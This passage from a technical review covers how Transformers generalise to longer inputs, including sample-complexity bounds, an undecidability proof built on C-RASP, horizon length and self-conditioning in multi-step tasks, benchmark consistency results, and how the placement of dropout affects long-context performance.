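With longer strings, a difference becomes visible with some probability. Suppose that there are $s$ symbols, all equally likely. In every state that is not final, at least one symbol moves the machine forward, so each new symbol does so with probability at least $1/s$. The probability that $K$ symbols are enough to reach the final state is then at least

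$$
a_C(K)=\Pr\left[\mathrm{Bin}\left(K,\tfrac1s\right)\ge C\right]=\sum_{j=C}^{K}\binom{K}{j}\left(\tfrac1s\right)^{j}\left(1-\tfrac1s\right)^{K-j}
$$

This is the chance of at least $C$ successes in $K$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $1/s$. It is zero when $K$ is below $C$. If the network trains on $N$ random strings of length up to $K$, then with high probability its error rate on random strings up to any greater length is at most

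$$
\frac{s}{s-1}\cdot\frac{B}{N\,a_C(K)}
$$

The number $B$ grows with the sizes of the trained network and of a network that implements the correct rule. Only the product of $N$ and $a_C(K)$ matters, so doubling the chance that a string is informative has the same effect as doubling the number of strings.

Let $N_0$ be the number of examples that would reach a chosen error rate if every string were long enough to be informative. The required number at length $K$ is $N_0/a_C(K)$. With two symbols and $C=15$, the formula gives the following values:

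| Maximum length K | $a_{15}(K)$ | Examples needed | Total symbols, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00003 | 32,768 $N_0$ | 491,520 $N_0$ |
| 20 | 0.02 | 48 $N_0$ | 966 $N_0$ |
| 25 | 0.21 | 4.7 $N_0$ | 118 $N_0$ |
| 30 | 0.57 | 1.75 $N_0$ | 52 $N_0$ |
| 37 | 0.91 | 1.10 $N_0$ | 41 $N_0$ |
| 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 $N_0$ | 60 $N_0$ |

In the worst case, a string of length 15 is informative only if all 15 symbols move the machine forward, which happens in one string in 32,768. Doubling the length to 30 cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of almost 19,000. Beyond length 37, the total number of symbols needed rises again, because nearly every string is already informative and extra length only adds symbols. If the compute per string grew with the square of its length, as it does for attention, the best length would fall only from 37 to 34.

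As a rule of thumb, training on strings of length $s$ times $C$, here 30, takes at most twice the smallest possible number of symbols. The strings need not all be this long. If their lengths are spread evenly from zero to $K$, a similar bound holds with somewhat larger values.

The same arithmetic explains why the flip-flop mixture worked, since it raised the share of informative reads. In the copying task, longer sequences helped for a different reason, by lowering the max-sum ratio.

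Henry and colleagues also prove that the trade-off is sometimes unavoidable. For some families of rules and some distributions of symbols, no learner can get the error below a multiple of $1/(N\,a(K))$, where $a(K)$ is the corresponding probability for that distribution.

#### An experiment with 15 letters

Henry and colleagues tested the prediction with ordinary gradient training. In the task $A_{15}$, a network reads a word written in a 15-letter alphabet and has to indicate, at every position, whether all 15 letters have occurred so far. A random 15-letter word has about a 1 in 335,000 chance of containing them all. The chance is about 9% at 30 letters and about 80% at 62. A training set of short words therefore contains hardly any in which the correct answer ever changes to "yes".

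The networks had one layer and 20 attention heads. For each combination of training length and number of training words, the researchers trained networks with ten seeds and kept those that fitted their training data perfectly. They tested these networks on 2,000 new words, each five times as long as the training words, and counted a word as correct only if the network was right at every position.

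Henry and colleagues found that, for the same total number of letters, training on fewer, longer words gave better accuracy than training on more, shorter ones. The combinations that reached 75% accuracy with the fewest total letters also used relatively long words. The same pattern held in two other tasks, one about counting alternating blocks of letters and one that requires an induction head. Henry and colleagues discarded the networks that failed to fit their training data, which matches the theory but leaves some combinations with as few as one network.

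When the number of training words stayed the same, Transformers needed longer words to reach high accuracy on tasks with larger alphabets or more alternating blocks.

#### How far the numbers apply to real models

The theoretical estimate is conservative even for $A_{15}$. With $s=15$ and $C=15$, the rule of thumb gives a word length of 225 letters, although a random word needs only about 50 letters on average to include all 15. The bound assumes that only one letter in 15 moves the machine forward. In $A_{15}$ this is true only when a single letter is still missing, because any letter moves the machine forward at the start.

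The bounds on $C$ are far too large to be useful as numbers for real language models. Henry and colleagues give two bounds and use the smaller. One contains the factor $F^{d+1}$, where $F$ is the number of values that the computer's number format can represent and $d$ is the dimension of an attention head. With about 65,000 values, as in a 16-bit format, and a dimension of 64, this factor has more than 300 digits. The other bound does not depend on $d$ but can grow exponentially with the number of different tokens, and language models use tens of thousands. They therefore present their result as a description of how the length and number of examples trade off, and do not predict a training length for any particular model.

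The theory also does not cover the flip-flop task, which the networks in this analysis cannot implement at every length, no matter how long their training examples are.

### Why no general formula exists

The bounds so far apply to networks with one or two layers or with strictly limited precision. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no formula for a sufficient training length can exist for a more general class of Transformers, even for networks with two layers.

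Their proof uses C-RASP, a small programming language that describes what Transformers can compute. A C-RASP program goes through a string and establishes yes-or-no facts about each position. It can check which symbol is there, combine earlier facts with "and" and "not", count how many positions so far satisfy some fact, and compare sums and differences of such counts. For example, a program can check that brackets balance and never nest more than four deep:

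- At every position, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets is between 0 and 4.
- At the end of the string, the two numbers are equal.

The depth of a program is the number of counting steps nested inside one another. This example has depth two, because it first compares counts at each position and then checks that the comparison held everywhere. C-RASP programs of a given depth can do exactly the same things as Transformers of that depth that round numbers everywhere except inside attention.

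According to a widely tested hypothesis, Transformers generalise to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that a C-RASP program can solve. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this framework the most predictive they know of.

Suppose a developer knows only that the correct rule is a C-RASP program of at most a certain size. There are finitely many such programs, and for any two that differ, there is a shortest string on which they give different answers. Training on all strings up to the length of the longest of these shortest strings would be enough to single out the correct rule. A sufficient length therefore exists for every program size, but it grows faster than any computable function. Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute this length, or even an upper limit for it, from the program size.

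#### From equations to strings

The proof relies on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists. Yang and colleagues show that a formula for the training length would provide such a method.

They first break the equation into small steps of the forms $x=c$, $x+y=z$ and $x\cdot y=z$. A string then represents the value of each variable by the number of times a letter occurs. Constants and addition only require comparing counts, but multiplication needs a trick. The string for 3 × 2 = 6 is

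$$
xxx\;\;zzz\,y\;\;ZZZ\,Y\;\;zzz\,y\;\;ZZZ\,Y
$$

The string contains three x's, two y's and six z's. The capital letters are separate symbols that help with checking. At every y, the z's so far must outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's, which forces each block of z's to have the right length. At every Y, the numbers of z's and Z's so far must be equal. C-RASP can make all of these comparisons. Together with a check on the order of the letters, they ensure that the number of z's equals the number of x's times the number of y's.

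The full program reads one such segment for each step of the equation and checks that each variable has the same value in every segment. It accepts a string only if the string spells out a solution, so if the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string.

Now suppose a formula gave a sufficient training length for programs of this size. A computer could run the program on every string up to that length. If the program accepted none of them, it would agree on all these strings with the program that always answers "no". Because the training length is sufficient, the two programs would also agree on all longer strings, so the equation would have no solution. This procedure would decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution, which is impossible.

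An equation's smallest solution can be so large that the correct rule outputs "no" for every string of practical length. A learner then cannot use training data to distinguish the correct rule from one that always outputs "no".

The two-layer bound of Izzo and colleagues does not contradict this theorem, because they assume that small changes inside a network cause only proportionate changes in its output. A test for exact equality violates this assumption. A string with a million a's and a million b's passes the test, but adding one b makes it fail, although the proportions hardly change. No short string with roughly the same proportions can represent both.

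#### A bound for fixed precision

A sufficient training length can be computed if the network also rounds the numbers inside attention, as real computers do. Yang and colleagues' bound on this length grows exponentially with the network's size and precision, and they prove that some rules need strings of exponential length.

One example is the rule that a string must contain at least $2^p$ a's. A one-layer network with $p$ bits of precision can implement it, but no string with fewer than $2^p$ symbols satisfies the rule. At 16 bits, a network that always outputs "no" would be correct on every string of up to 65,535 symbols.

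### Hard rules and ordinary tasks

A worst-case theorem shows only that some rules are this hard, and these need not include addition or copying. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols worked at 150, and others trained at 40 worked at 500, though accuracy eventually falls at greater lengths. A developer can also measure accuracy on longer inputs for a particular task, even if no formula guarantees accuracy beyond the lengths tested.

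The theorem assumes the most favourable conditions, in which every string up to the training length is available and the learner fits them all perfectly. The guarantee is missing even then, so gradient training on a sample could not provide it either. The exponential bound for fixed precision assumes the same conditions, so a training length that is sufficient in theory may still fail in practice.

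Zetzsche and colleagues narrowed this gap by asking which long strings a learner needs. They represent strings in compressed form, so a million a's followed by one b takes only a few characters. For the fixed-precision part of C-RASP, they proved that two different programs always differ on some string with a short compressed description. A suitable training set can therefore concentrate on highly repetitive strings. The number of examples that suffices falls from doubly exponential to exponential in the size of the program, although the strings may still be extremely long.

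Their result also helps explain a puzzling failure on parity. Transformers are bad at telling whether a long string contains an even number of a's, a task that C-RASP cannot express. If strings may contain at most $k$ a's, a C-RASP program can do the task, so the hypothesis predicts that Transformers will generalise to longer strings. In experiments, they fail to do so even with $k$ as low as 50.

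The number of examples needed may explain the failure. The upper bound on this number grows exponentially with $k$ for limited parity, but only polynomially for checking whether a string contains more than $k$ a's, because a much shorter program can express that rule. An upper bound cannot prove that parity needs so many examples, but the experiments support this explanation, since networks generalised to longer strings much better on this counting task than on limited parity.

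## Model size and the number of steps a model can carry out

Larger Transformers did not reliably do better on the flip-flop task, and in Nogueira and colleagues' addition experiments, the choice of seed obscured any effect of size. But many practical tasks consist of hundreds of steps that all have to be right, so an improvement too small to notice in a single step can decide whether a model finishes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this point to make the strongest case for scale, by which they mainly mean the number of parameters.

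### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure how well a model carries out a plan, separately from whether it can make one or knows the relevant facts. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In every turn, the model receives one or more of the words, adds their values to a running total and reports the result. For example, if "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31, "doubt" −64 and "cable" −32, the total is 57 after a first turn of "alarm, coach" and −39 after a second turn of "doubt, cable".

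The words specify the model's next step, and the dictionary contains all the information it needs, so a wrong total is a closed-domain hallucination.

The task resembles a flip-flop with a larger memory, because each new total replaces the previous one. Sinha and colleagues also tested its parts separately. Models were nearly perfect at looking up a word's value and at adding two given numbers. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly over the turns, and it declined faster when they also had to look up the values. The difficulty thus lies in updating the total while looking up values.

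### From the accuracy of one step to the length of a task

Sinha and colleagues define the horizon length $H_s$ as the number of steps after which the chance of having made no mistake falls to $s$. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before. It then gets $t$ steps in a row right with probability $p^t$. Setting $p^H=s$ and taking logarithms of both sides gives

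$$
H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}
$$

The formula leads to these approximate horizons:

| Accuracy per step | 50% chance of no mistake | 80% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When $p$ is close to 1, $H_{0.5}$ is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising $p$ from 99% to 99.5% adds about 69 steps, while raising it from 99.5% to 99.9%, a smaller gain in accuracy, adds about 550.

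The illusion in the paper's title comes from tests made of short questions, which show ever smaller improvements as models approach 100%, even while the length of the tasks they can finish keeps growing. Sinha and colleagues cite a March 2025 finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of software tasks leading models completed half the time was doubling about every seven months. Under the formula, this only requires the error rate per step to halve over the same period.

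The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate a user requires. For the same model, the horizon at a 99% success rate is only 1/69 as long as at 50%.

The derivation assumes that accuracy per step is constant and independent of earlier steps, and that the model never corrects itself, so a single mistake ruins the task. Sinha and colleagues make both assumptions only for illustration, and their own measurements contradict the first.

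### Larger models last longer

The experiment used two families of open models, Qwen3 (4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4, 12 and 27 billion). Each turn gave the model one word, and it had to answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning. Each model played 100 games.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Larger models kept the total correct for more turns, and the benefit of extra parameters did not shrink as the models grew. This is informative because researchers usually credit large models with knowing more, and the task requires no outside knowledge.

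The horizons were still short. The best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below a 50% chance of having made no errors within 15 turns. By the formula, that means an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per step, whereas a model with a constant 99% accuracy would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Direct measurements also showed that accuracy on individual turns fell as the games went on. Even models that did very well over 100 turns got worse when the game continued.

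One suggested explanation for why size helps with such a simple task is that a larger network may contain several circuits for the same job, whose errors partly cancel out. Sinha and colleagues tried to imitate this by sampling many answers from Gemma3-12B at each turn and taking the most common one. This helped only slightly and did not match a larger model. If five samples were each right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong less than once in 800 turns. The small gain therefore suggests that repeated samples from one model tend to share the same mistakes.

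The comparison has some weaknesses as a test of size. Sinha and colleagues used finished models instead of training their own, so other differences in training may have contributed to the results. They did not fit a mathematical law to the trend because they had at most four sizes per family. About a tenth of the samples broke the required answer format and were counted as errors, and smaller models broke it more often. Qwen3-8B did so most often, because it wrote working such as "39 + 51 = 90" in the space reserved for the result.

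The trend also held when the models always chose their most probable token, and larger models still lasted longer when they could write out their reasoning and received ten words per turn.

How the steps are divided into turns also affects performance. For the same total number of steps, Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma3-12B did best with either very few or very many words per turn. A horizon measured in one format may therefore not apply in another.

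### When earlier mistakes cause new ones

Accuracy could fall over the course of a game because the text gets longer, or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right value to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old error did not automatically produce a new one.

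With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, which shows that length alone does some harm. Larger models had much less of this decline, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3) were almost perfect at turn 100.

Accuracy dropped further when the history contained errors, and the drop grew as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It also affected the three largest models, so adding parameters did not remove it. It probably occurs because language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a transcript full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more probable. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains correct examples. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, which may be why increasing size does not prevent self-conditioning.

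These results contradict the formula's assumption about accuracy, because accuracy varies with length and, through self-conditioning, depends on earlier steps.

However, self-conditioning cannot explain the short horizons, because a horizon ends at the first mistake, and until then the history contains no mistakes to imitate. Qwen3-32B must have made its early errors for some other reason. Larger models make their first mistake later, but self-conditioning means that it can still lead to others. This matters in tasks where later steps still count after an error, such as a long session in which a software agent could notice a mistake and recover.

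Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in published records of agents that had failed at more realistic tasks. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. They made these estimates by reading descriptions of each failure, and acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

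#### What reduces self-conditioning

Asking models to check their previous total before continuing helped Gemma3 models in early turns, but the checks used up the space available for text, and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing gained almost nothing, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better. In this game the latest total summarises everything before it, so the model loses nothing it needs. The method would fail in a task where an early detail matters later.

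Written-out reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models trained to use it. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning trains such models by rewarding correct final answers, which may weaken their tendency to simply continue the text. Their earlier reasoning also disappears from the history after each turn, and they did not refer back to previous answers when working out a new one.

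Gemma3 models that were merely instructed to reason step by step still made more mistakes when their history contained more of them. This result is less certain because the researchers had to invent flawed reasoning for the earlier turns, and it is hard to make such text resemble what a model would actually write.

### How many steps fit into one answer

In another experiment, the models received all the words at once and had to report only the final total. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of words at which a model was still right at least 80% of the time.

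Without written-out reasoning, no model got beyond six words, not even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, or Kimi K2, with about a trillion. Size therefore did little to replace intermediate steps. In principle, a Transformer can learn to add a list of numbers in a single pass, since the additions do not have to happen one after another, so the researchers repeated the test with multiplication of two-by-two matrices, which is generally believed to require more sequential steps. No model could multiply even two matrices without written-out reasoning.

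With written-out reasoning, the numbers were far higher. These are the results from 2025:

| Model | Steps in one answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If the horizon formula applied, GPT-5's result would mean about one uncorrected error in 9,750 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's about one in 1,900. The tests used only 20 to 50 samples per model because of the cost, so small differences between models are not reliable, but the gap between GPT-5 and the others is large. This gap is not clear evidence about the effect of size, because the models also differ in their training and in how much text they generate before answering.

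One result suggests that a model's design matters separately from its size. Qwen3-Next, which combines ordinary attention with layers that carry a memory forward, completed more steps than bigger models that use only ordinary attention. This is similar to the small LSTM's success on flip-flops. However, Qwen3-Next also differs from the bigger models in other ways, which could explain its advantage.

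All these models are now several generations old. A newer benchmark, *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), tests agents that run simulated scientific experiments over many rounds. Its longest campaigns are no harder at each stage than those one level below. Yet the model Flash succeeded in 27 of 252 of them, and a model with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 5 of 112. A reference solver succeeded 92% of the time. On group-testing problems, where an agent tests many items together to find the few that matter, Flash's success rate fell from 96% to 6% when the campaigns grew longer.

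The two levels differ in more than length. In the longest campaigns, the oldest records drop out of the text the model can access, so a wrong conclusion may come from missing information rather than a mistake in using the records. Stronger models can also do much better on the benchmark. In 84 episodes from its frontier tier, a model called Sol succeeded 71 times, compared with 32 for Flash, 7 for the 27-billion-parameter model and 79 for the reference solver.

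### When a larger network does worse

Keeping a running total involves repeating one kind of step. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on invented facts and found that other kinds of reasoning respond differently to model size.

Their facts concern two groups of ten entities each. Labelled relations connect the members of each group, and the pattern of relations is the same in both. If relation 17 leads from A1 to A2, it also leads from B1 to B2, which are their counterparts in the other group. The training data contain three kinds of statement:

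- **Single relations:** from A1, relation 17 leads to A2.
- **Chains of two relations:** from A1, relation 17 followed by relation 52 leads to A3.
- **Counterparts:** A1 corresponds to B1.

The researchers left a tenth of the chains and a tenth of the counterparts out of training. Completing a missing chain requires compositional reasoning, which combines two known relations. Naming a missing counterpart requires analogical reasoning, because the network has to find the entity that plays the same role in the other group without ever having seen the two paired.

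Compositional reasoning improved steadily with model size, which Minegishi and colleagues note agrees with earlier work by Redhardt and colleagues (2025). Analogical reasoning emerged later in training and was much less predictable. Networks with 64-value vectors almost never learned it. Those with 128 or 256 values were more likely to, but learning it became harder again at 512. Networks with more layers could also do worse than those with fewer.

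The result for layers may be an artefact of the training settings. Minegishi and colleagues used the same settings for all depths, and deeper networks performed well once the researchers adjusted the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. Comparing sizes with fixed settings can therefore make a large network look worse than it is. The same explanation might apply to the widest networks, although the researchers report the recovery only for depth.

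The measurements are also noisy. There are ten pairs of counterparts, so leaving out a tenth removes one pair, and each result is averaged over only three seeds, far fewer than in the flip-flop study.

In some settings, a network learned to name missing counterparts but lost the ability as training continued. Analogical reasoning never emerged when there were only 100 different relations, because so few relations do not distinguish the entities well enough to identify which ones play the same role.

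Similarly, moderate weight decay values of 0.01 and 0.1 made analogical reasoning appear earlier, but a value of 1 prevented it. Compositional reasoning still appeared at a value of 1, so the right amount of regularisation can depend on which skill a developer measures.

Inside the successful networks, the vectors of counterparts had moved into matching arrangements. Adding one fixed vector to an entity then gave approximately the vector of its counterpart:

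$$
\text{B1}\approx\text{A1}+f
$$

The same $f$ works for every pair, so a network with this arrangement can also answer for pairs it has never seen. Extra parameters alone do not create the arrangement, because a network can instead store every training pair separately. The researchers found similar arrangements in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, but this evidence is correlational and does not prove that the models rely on these arrangements.

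As in the experiment of Behnia and colleagues, these errors are not closed-domain hallucinations. The networks are far smaller than language models, and this experiment gives no reason to expect large language models to get worse at analogies. It does show that larger networks can improve at one type of reasoning without improving at another, even when they learn both from the same data.

### Right once and right every time

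The horizon formula starts from an average accuracy per step. *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of easy questions by Kelly and colleagues, shows how much such an average can leave out. Its questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. A model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

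The top five models were right about 97% of the time on average and passed 85.8% of the families. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, they would have passed $0.97^{16}$, or 61%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and passed 92.4% of the families, compared with the 70% that independence would predict.

Errors are concentrated in a minority of questions, and the models answer most of the others correctly every time. In a long task that repeats a few operations, a model may therefore complete many more steps before failing than the formula predicts from its average accuracy, or far fewer if the task includes an operation the model often gets wrong.

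The clustered errors were still intermittent. The top five models all scored 100% on a looser measure that requires only one success in four attempts, so they could evidently solve every family, but not on every attempt. Across all 18 models, the difference between the loose and strict measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Results were similar on *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark that asks models about changes in the landscape using four decades of satellite images. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 193 of 226 questions (85%) correctly in all three attempts, 20 in none and only 13 in one or two. Its average accuracy was about 89%, so if its errors had been independent, it would have answered only about 70% of the questions correctly all three times. Unlike the top models on *Humanity's First Exam*, it also had a group of questions that it never got right.

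A single run can miss differences in how consistently models solve problems. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 solvable problems in every run. GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three runs, although the margins of error of the two models' first-run scores overlapped.

#### Errors of vision and errors of reasoning

On *Humanity's First Exam*, 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, which have little to do with reasoning. These include misjudged positions, directions or paths in an image (31% of wrong answers) and miscounted objects (another 23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. One question, for example, asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

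Images appear in 316 questions, and the other 228 contain only text. Even if all the remaining 27% of wrong answers came from the text questions, models would still make about twice as many errors per question with an image as per question without one. These shares cover all 18 models, so the balance may differ for the best five. *EarthRecord* has a comparable split. When its six leading models had to be right in all three attempts, their scores fell by 6.8 points on mapping questions but only 2.4 on questions they could answer by computing from recorded variables.

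Kelly and colleagues also found that letting models reason for longer helped far more on text and symbols than on images. Extra written steps can correct a calculation error, but they help less if the model has misread the image.

The part of the exam closest to flip-flops and running totals is small. Eight families, or 32 questions, test whether a model can manipulate symbols strictly according to a rule, and another three families test basic arithmetic.

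The exam also makes models look worse than a random sample of easy questions would, because its questions were chosen for being difficult for AI. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four attempts. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the accuracy of the best models.

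It is difficult to say how much size contributes to consistency on these tests, because they compare finished products, which differ in more than size. Smaller and cheaper models often did worse. On *EarthRecord*, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on 83 questions, more than six times as many as Claude Opus 5.5. Qwen 3.7 Flash had only 53 mixed results, but this was largely because it was wrong every time on 129 questions, so a lower count does not necessarily indicate a better model. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's flagship model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 80.5% of the families, the lowest score in the top five.

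## Dropout and weight decay in language models tested beyond their training length

Embedding dropout and attention sharpening both reduced errors on the flip-flop task, but the networks were small and the test strings were no longer than the training strings. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) tested whether regularisation also helps language models on inputs longer than those they were trained on. They found that weight decay can make length generalisation worse, and that dropout can greatly improve it if applied in the right place in the network.

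### Overfitting to the training length

A network can overfit to the length of its training examples even if it does well on new examples of the same length. *Sequence Length is a Domain* (Variš and Bojar, 2021) describes this in Transformers trained on string editing and machine translation. Their performance dropped sharply on sequences longer or shorter than those in training, because they still produced outputs of the lengths they had been trained on.

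Vasylenko and colleagues show that this kind of overfitting can develop gradually. They trained Transformers with 400 million parameters on 40 billion tokens of text, in sequences of about 2,000 tokens. During training, they tested the models on inputs of about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens with RULER, a set of synthetic tasks for long inputs.

With a standard weight decay of 0.1, scores on inputs longer than those seen in training peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 of about 80,000 training steps and then fell. Without weight decay, scores peaked 55% higher, at about 44,000 steps, but fell to almost half that peak by the end of training. By then, the models with weight decay failed once inputs reached twice the training length.

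Ordinary training would continue well past these peaks. At about half a million tokens per step, the peak with weight decay came after 15 to 36 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla scaling law, a common guide to how much data a model of a given size needs, gives about 20. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) note in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* that developers typically train for several times longer than this to get the best performance.

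Vasylenko and colleagues plotted the best of three seeds, chosen by its scores on the longer inputs, to show that even the best model with weight decay overfits badly. The average model without weight decay also overfitted more than its curve suggests, so the 55% advantage is not typical.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu had already found the same decline in recurrent models. They trained a Mamba 2 model with 85 million parameters on sequences of about 1,000 tokens. It handled longer inputs well until it had trained on more than 7.5 times the recommended amount of data. Larger models also needed longer training sequences to generalise.

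Size had a similar effect on Transformers in *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025), which proposes a new positional encoding. A model with 120 million parameters, trained on sequences of 512 tokens, retrieved a hidden passkey more than 80% of the time from texts up to 512 times as long. Larger models did poorly at much shorter lengths. Another 256 training steps on sequences of 1,024 tokens helped models of every size, and the largest, with 1.1 billion parameters, improved most.

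More training steps and more parameters can therefore make a model worse on long inputs while it keeps improving on ordinary ones. These results alone don't justify dropping weight decay, because Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that models pretrained with stronger weight decay gained more from later fine-tuning. The size of the harm may also depend on the learning rate and the number of training tokens, since *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) reports that performance beyond the training length is sensitive to both.

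### Why the position of dropout matters

Developers of large language models have mostly stopped using dropout. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used a rate of 10%, but papers on newer open models such as LLaMA report no dropout. These models usually process each training text only once, so they hardly overfit in the ordinary sense.

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, compared pretraining with and without dropout in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Models pretrained without dropout were better at predicting text, judging grammar and answering questions. Using dropout only in the first 35% of training also hurt performance. The study did not test length generalisation.

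Vasylenko and colleagues argue that the usual position of dropout causes part of the problem. In a Transformer, each attention or feed-forward sublayer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. Before the next sublayer uses this sum, a normalisation step divides it by its root mean square:

$$
\hat{x}_i=\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_j^2}}
$$

Common implementations apply dropout to a sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream. With rate $p$, dropout sets each value to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the remaining values by $1/(1-p)$. On average, this leaves the mean of all the values unchanged but increases their mean square.

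Suppose a sublayer's output is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the running sum contains nothing else. With $p=0.5$, dropout might turn it into (2, 0, 2, 0). The mean is still 1, but the root mean square has risen from 1 to 1.41, so the mean after normalisation is 0.71. When the model is in use, dropout is switched off and the mean after normalisation is 1, so the next layer receives larger inputs on average than it did in training.

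In general, dropout raises the mean square of a sublayer's output by a factor of $1/(1-p)$. If $\kappa$ is the mean square of this output divided by the mean square of the whole sum, the mean square of the sum rises by a factor of $1+\kappa p/(1-p)$. Normalisation divides by the square root of that, so in training it multiplies the mean input to the next layer by

$$
\left(1+\frac{\kappa\,p}{1-p}\right)^{-1/2}
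$$

For $p=0.3$ and $\kappa=0.5$, this gives $1.214^{-1/2}$, or about 0.91, so the mean is about 9% smaller in training than in use. With $p=0.1$, the difference is less than 3%. The formula covers only dropout on the latest output. The total shift can be larger because noise from earlier sublayers remains in the running sum. If the values average zero, the mean does not shift.

#### Dropout after normalisation

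Vasylenko and colleagues move dropout to just after normalisation. The next layer then multiplies the values by its weights with no normalisation step in between, so the mean stays the same in training and in use, although the variance still differs. If the normalised values have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.64, dropout with $p=0.3$ raises the variance to 1.07 during training.

Their second method, Variance-Preserving Affine Dropout (VPAD), corrects this too. It replaces each normalised value with

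$$
z_i=\alpha\,b_i\,\hat{x}_i+\beta,\qquad
\alpha=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{(1-p)(\sigma^2+p\,\mu^2)}},\qquad
\beta=\mu\bigl(1-\alpha(1-p)\bigr)
$$

Here $b_i$ is 0 for a dropped value and 1 for any other, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's normalised values. In the example, $\alpha$ is about 1.11 and $\beta$ about 0.14. VPAD sets dropped values to 0.14 instead of zero, and multiplies the others by 1.11 and adds 0.14. This restores the mean to 0.6 and the variance to 0.64.

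The correction is exact for individual values, but the next layer combines many values that are slightly correlated, so a small mismatch remains. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the variance of these combinations differed between training and use by an average of 6% to 9% with VPAD, compared with 29% to 37% with ordinary dropout after normalisation.

In the 400-million-parameter models, which used a dropout rate of 10%, the position of dropout made a large difference to needle retrieval, a test where a model has to find one item hidden in a long text. At four times the training length, VPAD scored around 50 out of 100, while ordinary dropout after normalisation scored below 30. Dropout in the usual position did worse on this test than no regularisation.

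VPAD also slowed the decline during training. By 12,000 steps, it had overtaken the models without dropout on RULER beyond the training length. At 44,000 steps, when the model without weight decay peaked, VPAD scored 60% higher.

### Results with a 3-billion-parameter model

Vasylenko and colleagues also tried dropout on SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They started from a version trained only on sequences of about 4,000 tokens. Some of its layers use rotary positional encodings and others have no positional encoding. They limited the rotary layers to a sliding window of the most recent 4,000 tokens, so that these layers would never process distances between tokens that they hadn't seen in training. The other layers could still access the whole input.

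They then trained this model on another billion tokens without increasing the sequence length. The table shows scores out of 100 on needle retrieval and on RULER as a whole, where 4K means 4,096 tokens. All the dropout rates are 30%, and only the model in the second row had weight decay in this extra training.

| Extra training | Needle 4K | Needle 8K | Needle 32K | Needle 256K | RULER 4K | RULER 8K | RULER 32K |
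|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weight decay | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
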